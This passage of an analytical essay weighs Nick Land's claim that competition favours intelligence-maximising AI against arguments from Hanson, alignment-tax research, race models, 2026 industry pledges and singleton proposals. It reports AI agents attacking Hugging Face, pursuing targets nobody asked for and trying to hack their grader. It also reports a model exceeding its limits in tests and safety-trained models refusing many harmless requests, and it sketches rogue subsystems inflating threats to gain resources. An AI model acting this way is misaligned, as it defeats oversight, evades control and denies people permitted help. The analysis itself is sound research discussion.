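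Hanson and Land also have different reasons to expect rapid change. Hanson's uploads multiply as fast as factories can build brains and bodies for them. They may think much faster than we do, but they need not be any wiser, and for a long time nobody knows how to redesign them. Land expects change to speed up because intelligence will make itself more intelligent. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about roughly this difference in 2008, when they shared a blog. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself so quickly that it surpassed everyone else, while Hanson expected progress to come from many competitors who sold to and learned from one another. Land needs both Yudkowsky's rapid self-improvement and Hanson's many competitors, which is why premise 1 is hard for him to defend.

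Property and law matter far more in Hanson's forecasts than in Land's. The colonists burn the commons because nobody can own an oasis before reaching it, and Hanson says it is especially hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against seeds travelling near the speed of light. But in the upload economy, contracts hold. Ordinary people lose most of their wages, but those who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads may get richer without working. If too many people own no such shares, Hanson would rather tax uploads and compensate the losers than ban copying.

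Hanson argues that billions of uploads would go on repaying loans to people they no longer need for much the same reasons that short people won't revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. Blond people might be next, and some of the short people's best friends are tall. He concludes that uploads should live and work among ordinary people under the same institutions, and adds in a footnote that a similar argument applies to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. The argument is reasonable for a world where the groups depend on one another. It is weaker if one group thinks hundreds of times faster and could easily tell which property claims it still needs. Land would probably say that such a group would stop paying. Still, Hanson's mechanism would protect people for a while, even if no one loved them.

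Hanson (2008) made the general point explicit. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures coordinate within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete, and how our descendants behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate at a crucial time. So he treats the strength of selection as something that can vary, whereas Land treats it as a fact about reality. (Coordination on the scale of a whole planet is a separate problem.)

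Hanson, an economist who has believed in evolution's power for thirty years, has lately worried that selection can be too weak. In "Beware Cultural Drift", a 2024 essay for the magazine Quillette, he argued that the world once had many cultures that competed and sometimes died out, but now has a few very large ones that rarely fail. He thinks selection among them has nearly stopped, so their norms can drift in harmful directions, and he takes falling birth rates as a leading symptom.

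Hanson and Land also differ in their attitudes to the outcome. Hanson's uploads are people, or at least began as people, and their lives seem worth living to them. He tells readers who don't want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". In another Quillette essay, "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" (2023), he treated AIs as a kind of descendant too, and pointed out that descendants have always ended up with values their ancestors would have disliked. Land doesn't expect heirs, and looks forward to an intelligence that belongs to no one and owes nothing to what came before it. Many readers will dislike Hanson's future, but people who care about human values can hope for more from changed descendants than from Pythia.

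### When more thinking stops paying

If Hanson is right that selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, or the most wealth to buy them with, more intelligence will often help. But an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake will keep acquiring it after it has stopped helping, just as a paperclip maximiser keeps making paperclips. This lowers its fitness, the same kind of disadvantage Land attributes to every other agent.

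For example, suppose AIs divide their resources between research on their own minds and building more hardware, and need both to grow. If an AI that spends a fraction *f* on research grows at a rate proportional to the square root of *f*(1 − *f*), the fastest-growing AI splits its resources evenly. One that values intelligence so highly that it spends nine tenths on research grows at only 60% of the maximum rate. The formula is invented, but any model in which growth needs something besides thought will have a best amount of research, and an AI that exceeds it will grow more slowly than one that doesn't.

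Hanson's colonisation model is an extreme case, because he assumes that technology has stopped changing. He thinks this is plausible once people know the laws of physics well and have explored a wide range of designs. The competition in the model is as ruthless as anything in Land, yet nobody gains anything by becoming more intelligent in general. Colonists put their resources into hard shells and early departures. As empty oases become scarce, seeds do benefit from better perception, which helps them avoid flying for centuries to a star that is already taken. But they need only enough of it to find somewhere to land. A colony that stayed behind for an extra thousand years to think would lose its place at the frontier, even though it would understand a great deal.

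Land could reply that a sensible agent that values intelligence would see all this, and would build hardware or launch seeds now so that it could think more later. That is true, but it is deferral, and if Land lets Pythia defer, he must let the paperclip maximiser defer too. A Friendly AI can't defer everything, so it might still lose, but not necessarily to an intelligence that values itself.

Land could also define "intelligence" as whatever makes a system win, including leaving early or having a hard shell. Mindless probes that took over the galaxy would then count as intelligent. Hanson's argument would no longer threaten Land's forecast, but only because the forecast would be true by definition, like "Gnon favours the survivors".

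Berglas reaches a different conclusion from a similar starting point. He imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers, one of which loses its goal through a random error and is left only with the goal of existing. Because it no longer has to make paperclips, it gradually displaces the others. He compares a fixed goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which will fall over sooner or later and won't stand up again by itself. His story describes another way an AI free of human purposes could arise by accident, which Land's argument requires. But the AI that wins in Berglas's story wants to exist, and seeks intelligence only because less intelligent rivals get displaced.

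Berglas calls existence the one "super goal" of every agent, including apple trees, or rather their genes. This goes too far, because genes don't have goals, and a thing can be good at lasting without wanting to last. Land, Hanson and Berglas all start from natural selection and conclude that the goals we give machines are at risk, but each expects something different to replace those goals. If selection favoured intelligence optimisation as clearly as Land believes, people who reason from selection ought to agree about it more often.

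### Ants

A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace's 2026 defence of Land, suggested that huge numbers of fast, varied and fairly unsophisticated agents might beat a few very intelligent ones. The commenter gave the example of ants, which are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so well, even though evolution gives them feedback very slowly. Small programs could adapt faster, the commenter argued, because they could reproduce using very few resources, mutate quickly, and copy useful tricks from their competitors much more reliably than DNA allows.

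Lumpenspace had partly anticipated this in a passage of the post headed "Fitness Generalizes", which describes shells, claws and camouflage as local solutions to local problems, but intelligence as "fitness across niches". A good claw helps an animal where claws are useful, while an intelligent animal can work out what a new place requires and make it. Lumpenspace argues that once intelligence exists, improving the machinery that makes expansion possible is a better strategy than making more copies, because a system that only fills space with copies of itself has stopped improving, and better systems will eventually overrun it.

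In the comments, lumpenspace answered more directly that ants aren't competing with us to control the future of the reachable universe. If they were, we could change their environment "on a whim" so much that they couldn't adapt.

People are very good at destroying large animals, which are few and slow to breed, but our record against small things that breed quickly is much more mixed. We eradicated smallpox, but bacteria keep evolving resistance to our antibiotics. From 1957 the United States government spent years spreading poison over the South to eradicate imported fire ants, and the ants ended up with more territory than they had at the start. A superintelligence would presumably be better at eradication than the government was, but its opponents would also be harder to eradicate than ants, since they could copy each other's defences in seconds.

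The idea of fitness across niches is stronger than the remark about ants, and it probably explains why humans live on every continent. But a generalist can do well in every niche without being the best in each. It has to maintain all its abilities everywhere, and in a niche that stays the same for long enough, a specialist can usually do the job with fewer resources. So how much intelligence helps depends on how often the situation changes. Hanson's frontier hardly changes, because one oasis is much like the next, so a simple seed that does the same thing every time may be hard to beat there.

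The best argument for lumpenspace's position here is that rivals are a source of change. If opponents keep inventing new weapons, no niche stays the same, and the ability to respond to surprises never loses its value. Hanson's model leaves this out. It ignores differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis, so nobody gains from outwitting a neighbour. A galaxy full of wars would reward intelligence more than the one he models.

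Even then, the winner need not have intelligence as its goal. A clever AI could design simple copiers, release them by the billion, and redesign them whenever they began to lose. This combination looks stronger than what either side of the argument about ants proposes. It would also work for an AI with almost any final goal, including a Friendly AI, if the AI could keep its copiers under control.

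The post by lumpenspace lists results that would count against its thesis. One is that agents optimising for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. This is a fair test, and an experiment with small programs could begin to address it. The experiment would also need a third kind of agent, one that seeks intelligence only while doing so is useful. That agent might beat both of the others, and its success would not support Land's argument.

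### Land on how competition destroys intelligence

Some of the best evidence that competition doesn't reliably reward intelligence comes from Land himself. In "The Monkey Trap", a gloomy natural history of our species, he says that humans could build a technological civilisation while relatively stupid because they have hands with opposable thumbs. Dolphins would have needed far more intelligence to do it without hands. So the species that got there first won partly because of its hands, and was not the most intelligent one that could have done it.

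Later in the post, Land borrows from the economic historian Gregory Clark the idea that selection for useful traits requires continuous downward social mobility. The successful have more surviving children than there are good positions for them, and many of these children must therefore move down the social scale and displace the children of the less successful. For people of any given intelligence, life keeps getting harder. They dislike this and use their intelligence to arrange a more comfortable world in which people can rise instead. Land thinks this reverses the selection, so that intelligence slows its own growth.

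The biology is doubtful, and Land states it more confidently than the evidence on inherited intelligence and social class supports. But he clearly believes that a fairly intelligent species can respond to selection pressure by relaxing it. Elsewhere he says that Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us. He could reconcile the two claims by saying that the relaxation is temporary, but then he would have to say how long it lasts, because even a temporary relaxation may be enough if it gives people time to build a Friendly AI.

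Land's *IQ Shredders* (2014) describes an even more awkward case, because the competition is commercial and works well. The term comes from Spandrell, another neoreactionary blogger, who applied it to Singapore. An IQ shredder is an orderly, prosperous city that attracts talented people, admits them selectively, gets a great deal of work out of every available adult, and specialises in valuable goods and services for a wider market. Talented people keep coming because they earn more there than anywhere else, but they are too busy to have many children. Spandrell put Singapore's fertility at 0.78 children per woman. The official figure at the time was about 1.2, but both are far below the rate of about two that a population needs to replace itself. Land concludes that the city uses up the talent it depends on.

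Commenters disputed the size of the effect. One argued that most very bright people have only moderately bright parents, so the supply would continue. Another, Gwern, answered that this doesn't remove the selection pressure, but he wasn't much worried, because he expected embryo selection and genetic engineering to become available before the cities could do much damage. A third thought automation was advancing far too quickly for the problem to matter.

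The logic of the Singapore case doesn't depend on who was right about the genetics. A market can pay well for intelligence while reproduction selects against it, because workers don't use their pay to have more children. Capital can therefore use up intelligence faster than it replaces it, although Land trusts it to select for intelligence. This can happen even though nobody in Singapore is behaving foolishly and no government has stopped the competition.

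Land sees only one way out, which he expects other reactionaries to dislike. He would convert the human species into "auto-intelligenic robotized capital" before the whole process collapses, replacing the workers with machines that can increase their own intelligence. This would repair the shredder, because a software worker's earnings can pay directly for more workers like it, and whatever the market rewards will multiply. But Hanson described that economy in 1994, twenty years before Land's post. The contract lawyer's copies multiply there because they are good at contract law and will work for very little. If one of them spent her evenings making herself more intelligent for its own sake, without increasing her earnings, that would be a frill.

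## Alignment taxes and races between developers

Many people who want Friendly AI to succeed also expect competition to hinder it, but they worry about competition among AI companies. Making an AI safe takes time and money, so a company that does it may fall behind one that doesn't, and the first very powerful AI may come from whichever company took the least care. People can hold this worry without agreeing with Land about what nature selects for, and most of them think the problem could still be addressed.

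### The alignment tax

An aligned AI is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want it to do. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra money, developer time or computing power needed to make an AI aligned rather than unaligned, or the performance lost by doing so. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to release an unaligned system. If aligning a system made it useless, people would have to choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. Most researchers expect something in between. Yudkowsky came up with the idea and Christiano popularised the term, according to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*. Land's opponents had therefore already accepted that giving an AI good goals might require sacrifices.

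Christiano distinguishes reducing the tax from paying it. Researchers reduce it by finding methods that make the aligned version of a system nearly as cheap and capable as the unaligned one. Developers pay it by bearing whatever cost is left. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists two ways to get them to pay, which are persuading individual developers and helping groups of them coordinate. A company that accepts a 10% handicap alone falls behind, but coordination can prevent this by having every company accept the same handicap. Land's fitness cost is always relative to a rival, so a tax that all the rivals pay does not affect who wins.

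Jan Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is how much worse alignment makes a model at some task. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing needed to make up the difference, so a model that has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer has a tax of 100%. The development tax is the work of aligning the model. He guessed that for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, this was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. The third part is the delay from alignment training, which took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and which the company could do in three by the time Leike wrote.

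These taxes do different amounts of harm in a long contest. Leike thought a model ten times larger would need about the same development work, so that work should shrink as a share of a growing company's budget. A performance tax applies every time someone uses the model, and he thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He also expected current methods to stop working once models do things that people can't evaluate, which could lengthen the delay again.

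### A race with two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety rival teams would give up to be first. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

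A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* is 1.5, enmity is 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both have chosen safety *s*, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, so it loses *ε*/2. The teams have no reason to change their safety further when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

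*s* = *µ*/(2*e*) = 0.75.

The chance of disaster is therefore 25%. With *n* teams the formula becomes *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* still at 1.5, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
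| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

More teams and more enmity unsurprisingly make things worse here. The effect of information is stranger. Suppose everyone knows the leader is ahead by 0.3. With enmity at 1, the second team gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will accept almost any risk to overtake. It can do so by setting its safety a little more than 0.3 below the leader's, as long as the leader's safety is above 0.3. The leader must therefore cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and it causes a disaster 70% of the time. In general, the most safety a leader can maintain without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so the closest races are the most dangerous.

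Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. But Armstrong and colleagues generally favour merging teams, and suggest building trust and sharing discoveries to reduce enmity.

The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. It treats safety purely as a handicap, but a comment on LessWrong's page *AI arms race* suggests that AI systems need some safety to work in the real world at all. If so, developers will supply that much even in a race. But real teams might behave worse than the model's teams, which know exactly how much risk they are taking. Before anything has gone wrong, a company can easily picture a rival releasing first, while the accident its precautions would prevent may never happen.

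### Choosing under pressure

In the example with two teams, each has an expected payoff of 0.375, because it wins half the time and succeeds in three quarters of those cases. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5. So both teams would prefer that neither cut corners, and each cuts them only because it can't rely on the other not to. A treaty, a law or a merger could give both the outcome they prefer.

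Land's competitors have no shared interest in a truce, since an unbound intelligence, like Shulman's Locusts, has nothing to gain from one. Land also thinks individual choices make little difference, because those who hold back will lose to those who don't. In the race model, by contrast, people make a bad choice under pressure but could have chosen differently.

The race between developers also ends when one of them wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so a careful winner might build a Friendly AI with no serious rivals, which would make Land's premise 1 false. But the race can do lasting harm with a much smaller alignment tax than Land's argument requires. Skipping a few months of testing would make little difference in a contest lasting thousands of years, but it might decide which company builds the first such AI.

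The two worries support each other in places. A company in a hurry might accidentally produce the unbound intelligence that Land's argument depends on, though the system would more probably have some odd goal left over from its training than a desire for intelligence. If the race has many rounds instead of one, companies that bear the alignment tax may shrink until less scrupulous ones buy them, and their founders' good intentions would then matter little. How quickly that would happen depends partly on the size of the tax, which researchers have begun to measure.

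### What safety training has cost so far

Most of the recent measurements use reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a set of dangerous questions. Training on short, formulaic refusals cut this to 0.8%, but the model's average score on difficult maths and science problems fell by almost half, to below what the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. Training on longer, reasoned refusals lowered the score much less, but the model still answered 30.8% of the dangerous questions harmfully.

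Other models or people usually write the refusals used in safety training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that this weakens reasoning because the model has to imitate an unfamiliar way of thinking as well as learn to refuse. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, reword the refusals in its own style and then trained it on the results. It kept most of its reasoning ability, but its average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% with the original refusals.

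Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went after the conflict more directly. Each step of training moves a model's parameters in some direction. Call the direction that improves safety *g*ₛ and the one that improves reasoning *g*ᵣ. If their inner product *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is negative, a step toward safety partly undoes the progress in reasoning. In that case the method replaces *g*ₛ with

*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) *g*ᵣ,

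which removes the part that works against reasoning and leaves the rest. If the inner product is zero or positive, there is no conflict and nothing to remove. They also mixed ordinary reasoning problems into the safety training.

The table gives average reasoning scores before and after safety training. The studies used different tests, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After |
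|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Reasoned refusals | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Short refusals, reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
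| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to mean much. One of the five tests behind these averages, the AIME mathematics exam, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by about 0.7. The averages also hide some losses. The 7B model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on a coding test but offset this with gains on other tests. When Sun and colleagues trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

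Refusals were a larger problem. A distilled DeepSeek model originally refused 4.7% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. After SAVeR², it refused 47.7% of them, or 22.3% with extra training meant to prevent such refusals. It would presumably refuse ordinary requests less often, since researchers choose these test requests to be confusing, but the model's skill at mathematics doesn't help a customer whose harmless request is refused. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that existing methods reduced the tax without quite eliminating it, and that still seems about right.

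Much of the early loss came from clumsy training, which is evidence against Land's argument. If safety and intelligence were opposed by nature, rewording the refusals should not have recovered three quarters of what the 7B model had lost. But these experiments measure the test points a model loses after one round of training to refuse dangerous requests. Refusing them is a small part of what a Friendly AI would have to do, and Land's argument requires a loss of growth that keeps recurring. It might recur if each generation of AI builds the next and each loses some performance to alignment. Leike mentioned this possibility, but none of these studies tested it.

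### Buyers want to give orders

For some kinds of alignment, the tax is negative. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given examples to guide it. They preferred the smaller model because it had been trained to do what they asked. Leike said that models without this training are hard to use because "they aren't trying to help you".

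An AI that earned nothing would struggle in a market, and unbound systems face further pressure because buyers want to give orders. A company that rents an AI to do its accounts will replace it if it works on its own project instead, however brilliant the project is.

But an obedient AI isn't necessarily a Friendly one. It serves whoever is paying, and some customers want to defraud people or make weapons. A Friendly AI would refuse them, but the market rewards refusal only when someone other than the customer can make the seller care about it. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with fairly cautious restrictions. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer, and more people adopted them. He warns that the products also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if buyers prefer a system that obeys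 them to one that obeys somebody else.

Buyers also can't reject a system for faults they haven't noticed. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, but he says similar though less severe incidents have happened there too. Both companies sell models that follow instructions, yet years of commercial demand for obedience had evidently not produced systems that stay obedient when working in large groups toward a difficult goal.

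Even if AI systems become perfectly obedient, the people giving them orders will still be competing with one another. A company can order its AI to work constantly on building better AI. While that order stands, the obedient system does much the same thing as Land's Pythia. One important difference is that the company can withdraw the order, but it may not feel able to while its rivals' systems are doing the same work.

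### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the race model, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. It is probably the year's best evidence for the view that promises made by one company alone won't survive competition.

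By September, Amodei was arguing that the whole industry had to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, the easiest step for a company to take alone because it doesn't slow development much. Amodei left the slowdown itself to the steps that would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

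Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that keeps a model private gives up revenue but can still use the model to build its successor, so this restraint does little to slow the race that most worries Amodei. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster.

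In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. No law required either step. If capability doubled every four months, a one-month pause would leave a company about 16% behind a rival it had previously matched. So a developer in a fierce race can choose to accept a substantial alignment tax, at least for a while.

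We can't infer from OpenAI's decision how far such restraint extends. A model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell as well as dangerous, and after the attack on Hugging Face another escape would have been a commercial disaster. Restraint would be harder with a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have a team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of all of this. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder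 attended the meeting with Trump, but neither signed.

The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, makes every company responsible for its own technology and allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Its four commitments don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". If the companies keep their word, they will all bear roughly the same modest alignment tax for controls and audits, which is better than leaving the most careful company to bear it alone. But a company that quietly drops its controls and audits will face no penalty unless someone finds out and objects.

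Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. His view of competition is nearly the opposite of Land's. He wrote that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...". He thinks companies can compete to be responsible, and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

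This mechanism is real, but it works only for precautions that engineers, customers or journalists can see and care about. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, and that having the lead speeds up everyone else. He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. In the race model's terms, he wants less enmity among American companies but accepts a great deal of it toward rivals abroad.

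Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed these companies closely, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He praised the commitment to evaluators but said the companies had not given them the full access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. He also thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate", so racing to get there makes other companies race faster for too little in return. Evaluators' access matters because agreements to slow down depend on checking. A company that can't tell whether its rivals are complying has the same reason to cut corners as it had before the agreement.

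Still, several of the leading companies said repeatedly in the autumn that they would rather go slower if the others did too. The two teams in the model would say the same, since each does better when both are safe, and this is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody's preferences matter. Governments were less interested. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejects a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times describes Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Even if the American companies could agree among themselves, they would still be in a larger race between states.

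## Whether competition can be ended

A race between states could end if one state won, or if the states agreed to stop and could enforce the agreement. Land's argument requires that neither happens, or at least that neither lasts, because Premise 5 is that nothing stops the competition before it has removed the AIs that serve human ends. But he also told Lê that a Chinese government with no rivals left could contain capital again, so he accepts that the outcome would be different if someone reached that position and kept it.

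Bostrom calls that position a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A dictator or a superintelligent machine could run one. A democratic world government would also count, as would a lasting alliance of great powers or even a moral code that nearly everyone held and enforced. A singleton might interfere with very little, as long as it could stop anyone from replacing it.

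### Changing what wins

Bostrom argued for a singleton in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), almost a decade before Land's posts, and he started from a similar fear. He describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing complexity and intelligence but eliminates everything we care about. In one, uploads find it profitable to replace parts of their minds with standard modules from specialist suppliers, until only modules are left and the economy is very productive but has nobody conscious in it. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up jokes, music, friendship and play because these take time away from work.

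Bostrom argues that activities such as dancing and writing poetry might not survive, even though evolution produced them. In his view, many of them were useful largely as displays, because doing them well shows health and intelligence that would be hard to fake. Minds that an auditor could inspect would have an easier way to prove their quality, so they might stop writing poems.

He concludes that if the kinds of mind we value are less fit than the alternatives, only a singleton could preserve them in the long run. It would do so by changing which minds are fit. The growth model from earlier suggests how little this might take. Suppose an unbound AI grows at a rate *g* and a bound one at *g* − *c*. If the singleton takes a fraction *τ* of the unbound AI's growth in tax, its rate falls to (1 − *τ*)*g*, and the bound AI keeps up whenever

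*τ* ≥ *c*/*g*.

With *g* at 5% and *c* at 1%, a tax of 20% is enough to stop the bound AI from losing, though it is still the worse competitor by Land's standards.

A Friendly AI that gained control first would be in an even better position, because it could decide who gets energy and computer chips at all. Land compares systems that are free to grow, but a new rival to this AI would have to start with whatever the AI had failed to guard. If the rival escaped with a thousandth of the AI's resources and grew at 5% a year against the AI's 4%, it would need about 690 years to catch up, and the AI would have all that time to find it. If the rival doubled every month and the AI stood still, it would need only ten months. So a Friendly AI could stay in control while growing more slowly than some rivals, but only if it noticed them while they were small.

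### Alexander's Gardener

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known reply to Land's way of thinking, much of which Alexander accepts. He calls competition that leaves everyone worse off "Moloch", after a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before losses from pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everybody runs one, everybody earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others have the same incentive, and the lake ends up filthy again. Alexander thinks much of history, including arms races, works like this. He also thinks that in the long run competition will make us trade away whatever we value for a better chance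 of winning.

Some neoreactionaries hoped to escape competition by building a well-ordered society behind a wall. Alexander replied that foreign armies, economies and technology would eventually get over the wall. This is Land's own argument against bound intelligences, applied to countries. Alexander concluded that the only solution is "to install a Gardener over the entire universe" who optimises for human values. The Gardener would be a Friendly AI with the powers of a singleton. Alexander took from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the idea that we might be able to build one.

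The fish farm example doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Switching off the filter gains a farmer $299 a month, so a fine of $300 would stop him, and a county government could collect it. The case for a Gardener depends on competitions that no existing authority governs, such as those between great powers or between star colonies. It also depends on good values being a serious handicap, as Carlsmith points out in an essay on the wish to control the future. He adds that Alexander seems unsure about this. Alexander describes a second god, Elua, who stands for kindness and art, and admits that Elua has somehow survived so far.

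### Why Land expects control to fail

Land thinks competition will continue, first because he expects exit to let capital and dissidents escape any central authority. He also thinks people will never agree about social ideals, so political orders will keep splitting.

This is a better argument against forming a singleton than against one that already exists. A company that dislikes French taxes can exit to Ireland, but under a world government with one tax code it would have nowhere to go. Space is an exception, since nobody on Earth could catch a ship that had left long ago at close to the speed of light. A singleton would have to control launches from the beginning or send out its own probes first. That would be hard, but much easier for a government that already controlled every rocket factory.

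His second reason is that a regime protected from failure stops learning. Land complains that "the Cathedral", the neoreactionaries' name for the universities and media they think govern the West, manages appearances instead of correcting mistakes. In "Hell-Baked" he writes that "Malthusian relaxation is the whole of mercy", meaning that kindness is possible only when scarcity eases. He thinks the same relaxation lets a society degenerate. He accepts that collapse can be slow, and gives Detroit and the Soviet Union as places where decline went on for decades.

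History gives this some support. Imperial China went for long periods without a rival of its own size, and its major dynasties still tended to fall after two or three centuries. But northern invaders overthrew several of them, and the Soviet Union competed with richer countries throughout its existence. Nobody has observed a regime with no rivals at all. Every regime we know of has also had to hand power to new people every few decades, and a machine might not have to.

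### Whether ruling would change the ruler

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace argues that even a successful singleton would have to watch for novelties, repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats that it couldn't fully model. All of this takes a great deal of intelligence, so lumpenspace concludes that a system doesn't escape the pressure to be intelligent by getting rid of its rivals.

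Most of that seems right, and it is a problem for the idea that a Friendly AI could take over the world and then stop thinking. But these are jobs, and a system can do a job without adopting it as a final goal. A museum has to hire guards, mend the roof and keep up with new methods of burglary for as long as it wants to keep its paintings, and it can do all this without becoming a security company. For the work to replace the goal, something would have to favour versions of the singleton that cared only about the work. In Land's argument, competition from rivals does this, but a singleton has no rivals.

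A singleton that governs a solar system will probably still contain a huge number of subsystems, and a subsystem that reports a growing threat every year may get more computers every year. Human security services have benefited from such reports. If the subsystems that exaggerate threats get more resources, and the singleton makes more copies of them, selection has started again inside it, and those subsystems may eventually take control.

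Animals face the same problem. A cell that divides faster than it should leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and if nothing stops those descendants, they kill the animal. Bodies are quite good at preventing this. Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as we do, yet they seem to die of cancer less often, and they carry about twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while we have one. So a very large system can suppress selection among its parts for a long time.

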